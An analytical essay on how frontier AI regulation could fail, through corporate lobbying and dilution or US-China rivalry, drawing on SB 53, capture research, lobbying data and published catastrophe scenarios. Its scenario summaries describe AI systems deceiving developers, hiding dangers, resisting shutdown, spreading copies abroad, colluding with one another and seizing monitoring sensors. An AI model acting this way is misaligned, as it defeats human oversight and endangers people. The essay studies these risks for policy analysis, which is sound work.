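# How AI regulation could fail to prevent catastrophe: industry dilution and competition with China

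## What would have to happen for AI to be regulated and still cause a catastrophe?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) for reasons such as privacy, discrimination and the safety of ordinary products. A smaller set of rules addresses the possibility that one of the most capable systems could contribute to a disaster. These include the European Union AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. Some people who expect AI to become very dangerous think that governments will pass more laws of this kind and that the laws will fail. They expect companies to get the rules weakened to protect profitable products, and they think fear of falling behind China will stop governments from ordering anyone to slow down.

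### Frontier AI and the routes to catastrophe

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Only a few companies can carry out a training run at that level, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. A regulator therefore has few firms to watch, but those firms are rich and can organise easily because there are so few of them.

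A law has to define "most capable" more precisely. The Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. In this scenario, "catastrophe" means far greater harm, on the scale of mass death or the permanent loss of human control.

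One route to catastrophe is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes engineered diseases among the dangers, because a single attack could spread around the world before anyone mounted an effective defence. It also describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Practical obstacles remain in turning a candidate molecule into a weapon, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much these hold attackers back.

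The other route is misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. This can happen without malice because developers train a model on examples rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and nothing in its training had distinguished that from collecting the coin. Such a mistake is harmless in a game. Bengio and colleagues say that for humans to lose control of a system, it would need the ability to undermine their oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allowed it to do so. Some experts think loss of control could lead to human extinction. Others think it is implausible, either because they believe AI will never have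 the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch the problem in time.

### The five steps

For governments to regulate AI and still suffer a catastrophe in the way the scenario describes, five things have to be true:

1. Frontier AI carries a risk of catastrophe.
2. Reducing that risk requires rules that cost developers something.
3. Companies get those rules weakened.
4. Rivalry with China prevents a slowdown.
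5. Nothing else stops the harm.

The safety cost in the second step is the money, time or capability a developer gives up to make a system safer. A developer gives up little by publishing a safety plan, but it may lose customers to a less cautious competitor if it holds back a finished model for further tests. Much of the harm that the tests might prevent would fall on people who never bought the product, so the developer has less reason to pay for them than society does. The scenario depends on this safety cost, because companies would have little reason to fight a law requiring safety if it were free or if buyers paid extra for it.

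Dilution leaves a rule in place but removes or weakens the part that would have reduced the risk. A California Assembly committee analysis lists several changes that narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The bill lost a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold may matter little if the most dangerous models come from the richest companies. Losing the audits is more serious, because the enacted law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any.

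A slowdown is a deliberate delay in training or releasing more capable AI, by one country or by several together. Regulation doesn't have to involve one, since a law can make developers protect their models from theft, test them and report accidents without delaying development much. The fourth step therefore matters only if such measures fall short because developers need more time to work out how to control powerful systems than the pace of development allows. People in the industry take that possibility seriously. In July 2026, staff at rival AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" AI development, though they did not ask any company to slow down now (Fortune, 2026). Such an effort would need verification, a way for each party to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it.

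The fifth step covers several developments, any one of which could be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Researchers might learn to build systems that reliably share their developers' aims. Monitoring might catch systems that do not. Public health measures might contain an engineered disease. A harmful but survivable AI incident, known as a warning shot, might move governments to act before anything worse happened.

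### How the steps combine

All five steps have to happen, so the chain can be no more probable than its least probable step, and it will usually be much less probable. If each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 50% per step, it is about 3%. These percentages are invented, but the arithmetic shows that a person can consistently think each step is more likely than not and still expect no catastrophe.

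The phrase "given that the earlier ones have happened" matters because the steps may share a cause. For example, the weakening of rules and the failure to slow down might each have a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 36%. If the same political climate produces both, it could be as high as 60%.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) identify four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity; humanity might ban the research that would make it so; powerful systems might have no goal that leads them to destroy people; or people might reliably detect and disable any that have such a goal. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. Cappelen,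 Goldstein and Hawthorne consider 90% unreasonably confident and put the risk at 5% or more. These figures cannot be used as a forecast for the next decade, because they cover a few thousand years and count a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction.

In the paper's scheme, a failed ban removes only one of four protections. But ordinary regulation, short of a ban, could also support the other three by making developers spend more on controlling and monitoring their systems. If companies dilute the law, several protections may weaken at once. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, Grossi (2025) argues on more general grounds that the relations between the protections make destruction more probable than it first appears.

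In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung makes the opposite complaint, that a list of ways to survive may be incomplete, in which case multiplying the probabilities that each one fails exaggerates the danger. For example, he says some futures with many powerful AI systems don't fit well under any of the four headings. A list of steps to disaster understates the danger because it gives the probability of only one route and leaves out all the others, such as an accident in a country where no company had lobbied against regulation.

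AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction through AI is so unlike any past event that nobody can estimate its odds from experience. This is a strong objection to offering 6.25% as a forecast, but a much weaker one to using the chain to see which beliefs the scenario depends on.

### Four kinds of regulatory failure

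"Regulation failed" can describe quite different situations. The simplest is that there is no law. A legislature may never act, or a government may withdraw its existing rules, as the United States did when it revoked Executive Order 14110, its 2023 order on AI. Pre-emption, in which a federal law or order blocks US states from making or enforcing their own rules, can also leave a gap if the federal government puts nothing in their place.

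A law can also be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Industry dilution is one cause, but lawmakers may also write a weak law without industry pressure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, but each developer defines the danger thresholds in its own plan. The protection the law gives therefore depends heavily on how good the plan is.

A strong law could also fail because nobody enforces it. Developers know what went wrong in their own tests, but regulators often do not, and some public institutions struggle to hire people who could find out. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator or lawmaker serves the regulated industry's interest instead of the public's, makes this worse. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows its approach from financial regulation, adds that companies have an incentive to improve their scores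 on whatever measures of risk the regulator uses, without reducing the risk. A company that did this could pass every inspection.

Finally, a country may have a strong law and enforce it well, but still be unable to apply it to foreign developers. *Beyond Training* (2026) states that a national regulator has direct power over companies inside its territory and none outside. A foreign provider that does not sell in the country is beyond the regulator's reach, and companies may also move to places with lighter rules. This would be tolerable for many products, because the country with lighter rules would bear most of the damage, but an engineered disease or an AI system outside human control would also endanger other countries.

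Profit and rivalry can each contribute to all four, by different means:

| Failure | How private profit can produce it | How rivalry with China can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No law | Companies defeat bills or obtain pre-emption | Lawmakers conclude that any restriction helps China |
| A law too weak to matter | Companies dilute the costly provisions | Lawmakers leave out any power to delay a model |
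| A strong law not enforced | Companies capture the regulator or withhold information | The government exempts work it considers strategic |
| Foreign developers escape | Companies move to a country with lighter rules | No agreement covers both countries |

The scenario depends most on companies diluting regulation, mainly for profit, and on foreign developers escaping it, mainly because of rivalry between countries. A strong American law would address the dilution but not the problem of foreign developers.

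### Why profit and rivalry are different problems

A company that weakens a safety rule saves money while other people carry most of the risk, whereas a government that refuses to slow down may sincerely believe that it is protecting its citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues, who treat the corporate race and the military race separately, give the example of a military leader who thinks that developing a dangerous AI system brings a 10% chance of catastrophe and that holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war. Going ahead can look rational to the leaders on both sides, so both countries end up in more danger than either wanted. Stricter lobbying rules would not help in this case, because nobody has bribed or lobbied anyone.

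A common political form of this reasoning is the China argument, the claim that restricting AI at home would give China the lead and so do more harm than good.

A government can impose the same rules on competing companies, but no government sits above competing countries to do the same. Anthropic's experience shows why companies might want such rules. The company had pledged to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped its safety research. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the new policy by a research group on AI governance, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in use. The company turned some planned protections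 into recommendations for the whole industry. A national law could make such measures compulsory for every American developer, which would remove the fear of American competitors but not of Chinese ones.

The heads of two leading AI developers described the difficulty in similar terms at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called an enforceable agreement to slow down on both sides "very hard". Both men have a commercial interest in not stopping alone, so their account of why they cannot is not neutral evidence, though it is consistent with the incentives developers face.

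The two causes can also reinforce each other. Competition with China gives a company a public-spirited reason to oppose a rule it dislikes on commercial grounds, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason motivated the company. A government that wants to stay ahead of China needs its leading AI companies, which gives them more influence when they object to a bill. And if the United States weakens its rules, Chinese officials who favour restraint will find it harder to argue for it at home.

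Policymakers and the AI industry may also each expect the other to deal with the problem. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes policymakers who assume that the companies have their systems under control and people in the industry who assume that regulation will fix things. Its industry example is Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that humanity would be more likely to rally as the risk grew. The writers are campaigners who rely mostly on their own conversations in Washington, so their evidence shows that this attitude exists but not how common it is.

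However, companies' pursuit of profit and the government's rivalry with China sometimes conflict. A government that fears China may force developers to spend more on protecting their models from theft than they would have chosen to. Large developers may even welcome some expensive rules, because heavy compliance costs can leave only large companies able to comply, as *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns. A rule with that kind of support could survive the lobbying that would otherwise ruin it in this scenario, though it would not by itself slow developers down.

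## How do published scenarios describe the failure?

Several people who worry about AI have written stories about how a catastrophe might happen while governments try, or don't try, to prevent it. The four below appeared between 2021 and 2026. In all of them, the harm comes mainly from misaligned AI, and fear of a foreign rival discourages slowing down. The stories differ much more in what governments do.

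### Governments that act too late or not at all

Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) is set in a world much like today's, where people pay little attention to the danger. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, begins with small failures, such as customer-service systems that give false information or insult people. Companies train the bad behaviour away, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety by itself. Later, more capable systems fake research data and steal from bank accounts. The companies respond in the same way and the number of recorded incidents falls, but nobody can tell whether the systems have become honest or have learned not to get caught.

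Karnofsky then imagines an argument inside a leading AI company. One person says the company should stop because it can't show the risk is low. A colleague answers that some less cautious company would go ahead anyway, so the first person suggests lobbying the government to regulate all of them. The colleague rejects this too, because other countries would catch up with the United States and their leaders would not obey American rules.

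Competition at home therefore rules out stopping alone, and a law could have solved that problem if not for competition abroad. Yet the colleague also refuses security tight enough to keep out a foreign government's spies, because it would take too much time. Someone who mainly feared another country getting the technology would surely have agreed to it. Karnofsky doesn't name China in this exchange, and leaves a blank for the reader to fill in with an authoritarian leader.

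The government does nothing at this stage, and the company never asked for a rule, so it has none to dilute. Then AI systems rob a bank with the help of the AI systems guarding it, and a new party campaigning for AI rights takes over a small country. Many people now call for an immediate halt, while others dismiss the incidents as anomalies and insist that their own country must stay ahead. By then AI runs too much of the economy for a halt to be practical, and humans permanently lose control.

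Karnofsky proposes safety standards that apply evenly to every company. He compares them to the US Clean Air Act. Few companies would choose to delay a product to reduce pollution, but they all have to once the law requires it. Such standards would cover American competitors. For foreign ones, he suggests treaties, and monitoring backed by sanctions, cyberattacks or even military force, which would be much harder to achieve than an air-quality law.

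In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, the White House knows far more about the danger. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research and keeps its best models in-house. It works hard to stay on good terms with the president, the only person who can stop it, since Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too badly informed. OpenBrain has promised to let Britain's AI safety institute see its models before deployment, but it counts only outside release as deployment, so the institute sees nothing. When weaker American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, the president already sides with OpenBrain.

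China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027 and stays about two months behind. By September even a short delay matters, because OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is speeding up research about fifty-fold. At that rate, two months of research equal roughly eight years at the ordinary pace. OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. An employee leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

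The researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and China is two months behind. As a compromise, OpenBrain's chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it more closely while work continues at almost full speed. AI 2027's summary notes that the people making the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. The scenario then splits into two endings.

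In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear but leave the cause in place, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' findings, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that America should not stop when it is winning. The president agrees, so rivalry prevents a slowdown even though China has asked for one. The American and Chinese AI systems eventually make a deal with each other, disguised as a peace agreement between the two countries, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

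In the "slowdown" ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead to a 6–4 vote the other way. Outside experts join the project, catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. Its replacement reasons in readable English, which makes it much easier to monitor, but it is less capable, speeding up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead, and the president restores it by shutting down the five trailing American companies' projects and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%.

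In this scenario, a slowdown lasts a few months, without China's consent, and then the race resumes. Humanity survives, and a small committee controls the most powerful technology in history. The scenario explicitly does not recommend this course.

### Governments that act and still fall short

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote a story about a more competent society, in which AI systems run factories, manage people's savings and design weapons. Humans increasingly judge these systems only by results. Early on, one system puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and another colludes with auditors to inflate a factory's earnings. In a war game, military drones corrupt a city's communications so that everything looks fine, then let the enemy take the city.

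People respond sensibly by penalising systems for frauds discovered later, checking the auditors, and installing more cameras and sensors. When untraceable drones start to steal and kidnap, governments introduce rules that make it easier to find out who is responsible. The rules work, and treaties prevent some of the worst abuses between countries.

None of this makes the United States much less competitive, because people can tell in advance which proposals would, and they strongly prefer the others. For a while they could still switch off the automated economy and work out what it is doing. But their AI systems forecast that the United States would become militarily irrelevant if it stopped and China did not, and they aren't willing to accept that. They keep adding ways to detect trouble in a world they understand less and less. Eventually the AI systems, which have learned to make sure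 no trouble is ever reported, seize the sensors, and the reports stay perfect while humans die or lose all power.

Christiano mentions corruption and AI-assisted lobbyists in a single sentence, but the ending doesn't depend on them and would be much the same if corporate lobbying were banned altogether. The rules that matter do what their designers wanted and fail without anyone weakening them. The country never adopts rules that would make it lose its competitive position, so nobody needs to dilute them.

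*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, is mainly about domestic competition. In its scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 is able to resist being shut down. Alignment is also slightly easier, and the US government somewhat more capable, than in AI 2027.

All three companies need revenue, so they release the kind of powerful models that OpenBrain kept to itself in the earlier story. A hospital network uses one of these models, made by NeuroMorph, to update its medication software. The model removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the software run faster, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. Its logs show that it had identified the danger and didn't tell the engineers.

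This warning shot prompts Congress to pass a long-debated law requiring companies to hand over their most capable models for national-security testing and providing $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. When OpenBrain's memo about Agent-4 leaks, the president orders a competitor's AI to examine it. The results are ambiguous, but the president has Agent-4 shut down, accepting that China may take the lead.

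By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. It later spreads more copies over the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. American law can't reach those copies. After an Iranian attack on an American company's data centre and nuclear threats from Russia and China, the main powers sign a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing for several months. Humanity keeps the Earth, but a secret deal between the AI systems gives the misaligned ones three-quarters of space.

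In this story, commercial pressure puts a dangerous product into a hospital, but it also alerts the public and Congress months before the worst of the danger. The story's author thinks releasing powerful models probably reduces the risk of losing control, because more people find out what the models can do. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but said similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. One reader thought four deaths would be forgotten within a day and guessed that it would take about 10,000 to change policy.

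### Where the lobbying is

| Scenario | What government does | Why it falls short | Part played by profit | Part played by China or other rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Nothing effective | By the time people demand a halt, AI runs too much | Companies hurry to market and don't seek rules | Other countries would catch up |
| Christiano | Adopts rules and treaties that work for years | It avoids anything that costs competitiveness | Investors and companies chase the boom | Stopping without China would mean military irrelevance |
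| AI 2027, race ending | Oversees the leading company jointly with its executives | The committee accepts quick fixes | Company leaders help decide whether to slow down | A two-month lead justifies continuing, and the US turns down a pause |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Requires testing and orders a shutdown | Copies of the AI are already abroad | Early release kills patients but alerts the public | China steals the model, and other states adopt it |

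Rivalry between countries is explicit in all four scenarios, but industry dilution of regulation is much harder to find. None of them describes companies stripping the expensive parts out of a bill as it moves through a legislature.

The clearest example of industry dilution in AI 2027 is OpenBrain's arrangement with the British. The promise to share models stays in place, but OpenBrain's definition of "deployment" leaves out the models that matter most. The chief executive's compromise over Agent-4 similarly replaces a halt with training and monitoring that place little burden on the company. AI 2027 also mentions in a note that the White House could help OpenBrain by pre-empting state laws.

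One likely reason for the gap is that laws usually take years, while the decisive events in AI 2027 take months, so there is no time for Congress to pass a strong law or for companies to weaken it. These stories offer little support for the view that industry dilution will be a main cause of disaster, so evidence for it has to come from what has happened to actual bills.

### What a detailed story can show

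A detailed story tends to feel more likely than a vague one, although added detail can only make it less likely. "A government committee decides to keep using a dangerous AI" is at least as likely as "a government committee votes 6–4 in October 2027 to keep using a dangerous AI". Judging the second to be more likely is what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Karnofsky wrote that the details of his scenario were very unlikely to match the future and that he wanted to make the underlying dynamics easier to picture. Christiano considered his own story unusually pessimistic about how hard alignment is and unusually optimistic about how well society copes. AI 2027 warns that its forecast becomes much less certain after 2026, and that progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. In its 2026 story, AI Futures Project argues that much the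 same dynamics could play out in 2030 or 2035, provided that AI improves very rapidly once it starts to automate its own development.

This is a fair defence of the general pattern, but it depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. Karnofsky told a sceptical reader that events like those in his story could take only a few years, while good regulation of a new problem often takes much longer. Rapid progress would also make a two-month lead more valuable and leave less time to study a warning sign. It is therefore a shared cause of several steps towards failure, most of which would be less likely if progress were slow.

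The four stories are not independent forecasts. Christiano said that other people's failure stories had shaped his. Kokotajlo worked on both of the later scenarios. The 2026 author was surprised to end up so close to AI 2027's slowdown ending, but admitted borrowing a central plot device from it. The author couldn't say whether the resemblance reflected something real about the problem or a lack of imagination.

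Comparing versions of a story is more informative than counting them. AI 2027 has two endings that share every event up to the committee's decision, so it evidently assumes that a couple of votes could change the outcome. This is a much weaker claim than that competition makes disaster inevitable. It is still only a judgement, because a story can show that a sequence of events is coherent but can't provide evidence that people would behave that way.

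### The case that AI is a normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the rapid progress these scenarios assume. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators before a new capability has much effect. Factory owners had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, largely because they had to redesign their factories around it.

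Regulation works fairly well in this account. Rules on medical devices already slow the use of AI where mistakes are dangerous, and new safeguards followed the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated trading contributed. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 ways institutions use machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

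Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a widely publicised tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. They use the example to explain why organisations are right to adopt complex AI slowly, but hospitals had adopted this tool before anybody noticed the fault. The hospital deaths in the 2026 story are therefore more plausible than they might seem from a general argument about slow adoption.

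Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more deeply with AI 2027 about where the danger comes from. They think that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so faster progress in the laboratory matters much less than it seems to. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does its damage inside the company that built it, without needing customers or a product regulator's approval. If an AI system could greatly speed up the development of its own successors there, slow adoption by hospitals and factories would offer little protection. If it couldn't, a two-month lead over China would stay at about two months, and the scenario's main argument against pausing would be much weaker.

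AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the two sides disagree on exactly this point. It forecasts that AI will start improving itself in a continuing loop within 2 to 10 years, and will become so capable that present estimates of its limits no longer apply. Evidence about how slowly earlier technologies spread can't settle whether that will happen. But Narayanan and Kapoor have a burden of proof too, because they describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone could accept it as the most likely future and still worry about a 10% chance of something much worse.

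Narayanan and Kapoor also object to drastic measures to keep superintelligent AI under control, which they think would do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that slow adoption does not protect against deliberate misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They propose strengthening the defences around the attacker's target, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA and other biological materials.

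They argue that restricting access to AI models would achieve less. Enriched uranium is hard to get, which gives inspectors something to control, but the main techniques for building AI are public and foreign competitors can match the best models within months. Restrictions would therefore have to become steadily harsher to keep working. This argument is strong for misuse but weaker for a system like Agent-4, which could try to disable the defences.

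Resilience also requires governments to act. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, assessed preparations for catastrophic risks as unfinished but "on track". Kapoor and Narayanan are gloomier in the 2026 essay, where they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming and note that Washington has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as audits and transparency requirements. They blame the federal government rather than lobbyists or China, saying it has too many points at which someone can block a decision and too little ability to coordinate its agencies. If it doesn't improve, they expect policymakers to resort to sweeping restrictions, which Kapoor and Narayanan oppose.

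## How do companies weaken a rule without defeating it?

To become law in the United States, a bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes. Opponents can block it at any of these steps. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that this makes stopping or diluting a bill much easier than passing one. Suppose an AI safety bill has 56 supporters in the Senate, and four undecided senators will vote for it only if the sponsor removes the audits. Most sponsors would choose a law without audits over no law, and the companies that disliked the audits would get what they wanted without defeating the bill.

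### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard explanation of why small groups often win such contests. Suppose a safety rule costs each of five companies $100 million a year and is worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people. Its total benefit of $3 billion a year far exceeds its $500 million cost. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend $10. People also benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they join it, so everyone is tempted to leave the campaigning to others. Five companies have less of this problem because they can easily see which of them isn't contributing.

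Campaigning for a rule that prevents a catastrophe is especially hard because, if the rule works, nothing happens and nobody can point to the people it saved. But someone who takes the danger seriously has far more than $10 at stake, and some of those people are rich enough to pay for a campaign themselves.

In 1971 another economist, George Stigler, argued that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this claim to large technology companies. Stigler was mainly thinking of established companies that wanted strict rules, such as licensing requirements, to keep new competitors out. Later scholars extended the theory to companies that want weak rules or none. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) calls a policy captured only if it harms the public and industry influence produced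 it. Under this definition, it isn't capture when a law is weak because legislators misunderstood the technology, or when a company lobbies fiercely but fails.

Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. A regulator that relies on a company for information may also hire its engineers, and the regulator's own staff may hope to work there later. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected industry to be eager to hire the officials who write the first AI rules. An honest official in that position can still come to see the problem much as the industry does.

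### How companies influence officials

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. They interviewed a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, Britain and the European Union, but nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

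Agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. For example, a company might offer its voluntary safety policy as the model for a law, or warn that regulation would mean losing a race with China. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and selective release of information in 9. Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important at the time. The former staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know them best, and compared arguing with them to debating the military about its own statistics.

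Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, although many worried about the industry's influence. The majority feared weak regulation or none, rather than strict rules that kept competitors out. The study is a good guide to the methods that well-placed observers noticed in early 2024, but it can't show how often those methods worked, and there was very little American AI law to capture at the time.

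American agencies usually have to invite written comments before they make a rule, and a company could in principle overwhelm them with technical material that nobody else can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 substantial comments submitted to 10 federal agencies in 40 proceedings about AI, using AI models to extract every source the comments cited. Businesses cited fewer sources than almost every other group. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work.

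This is good evidence against the idea that companies capture regulators by citing more sources than other commenters. It is weaker evidence that companies lack influence, because the study measured what people sent to the agencies, not what the agencies did with it. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. If companies can influence rules with fewer citations, they presumably rely on something else, such as meetings or a regulator's respect for their expertise.

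Companies may also influence research before anyone cites it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article calling for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence and found that 5 of its 17 authors had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. The five included a vice-president of Meta and founders of several AI companies. A legislator who took the article for independent advice would have been misled, though the affiliations don't make it wrong.

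In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common were attempts to shape the public story, especially by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. Many of these instances would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' stricter definition, because arguing that regulation stifles innovation is ordinary politics unless it produces a policy that harms the public.

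### Seven places to weaken a rule

Imagine a state law under which any developer that spends over $100 million on training a model must have an outside laboratory test it for dangerous abilities, and may not release the model until it passes. Companies could weaken it in at least seven places:

| Part of the law | Invented change |
|---|---|
| Who has to comply | The spending threshold rises to $5 billion, which exempts all but one developer. |
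| What they have to do | Developers must "consider" the test results before release, but a model no longer has to pass. |
| Who checks | Developers may run the tests themselves. |
| Penalties | The maximum fine falls from 5% of annual revenue to $1 million. |
| Start date | The law takes effect in five years instead of one. |
| Budget | The agency gets enough money for 4 inspectors instead of 40. |
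| Pre-emption | Congress cancels the state law and requires only a published safety summary. |

After the first six changes, the state still has an AI safety law, and its governor can still sign it publicly. The budget cut is probably the hardest for the public to notice, because it doesn't require amending the law and can happen years later. The start date matters more for AI than for most products, since developers may release several generations of models in five years.

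Experts interviewed in 2024 described companies' attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by raising the computing threshold for advanced models and widening an exemption for open-source software. They also worried that companies would get duties moved from a model's developers to the businesses that use it, such as hospitals, which can check how they use a model but can't retrain it.

The effects of small changes also multiply. Suppose outside testing gives an 80% chance of catching a violation and the fine is $100 million. The expected penalty is 0.8 × $100 million, or $80 million. If self-testing lowers the chance to 20% and the fine drops to $10 million, the expected penalty falls to $2 million. The first change alone would cut the expected penalty to a quarter and the second to a tenth, but together they cut it to a fortieth. A legislator who considers each amendment separately could easily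 miss the combined effect.

Companies can also head off a law by promising to do the same things voluntarily. In September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and external audits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The external audits go beyond what some laws require, but a company that skips one breaks no law.

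### What the industry spends on lobbying

More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI at least some of the time. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 such lobbyists in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Many have several clients, and 82% of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings involved companies or their trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

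These totals overstate lobbying on frontier AI. They include anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once in the year, and many clients were in fields such as health care and finance. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) put spending on AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025.

Spending has continued to rise. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae added up the companies' own filings and got $5.79 million, and attributed the difference to accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*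 (Gold, 2026).

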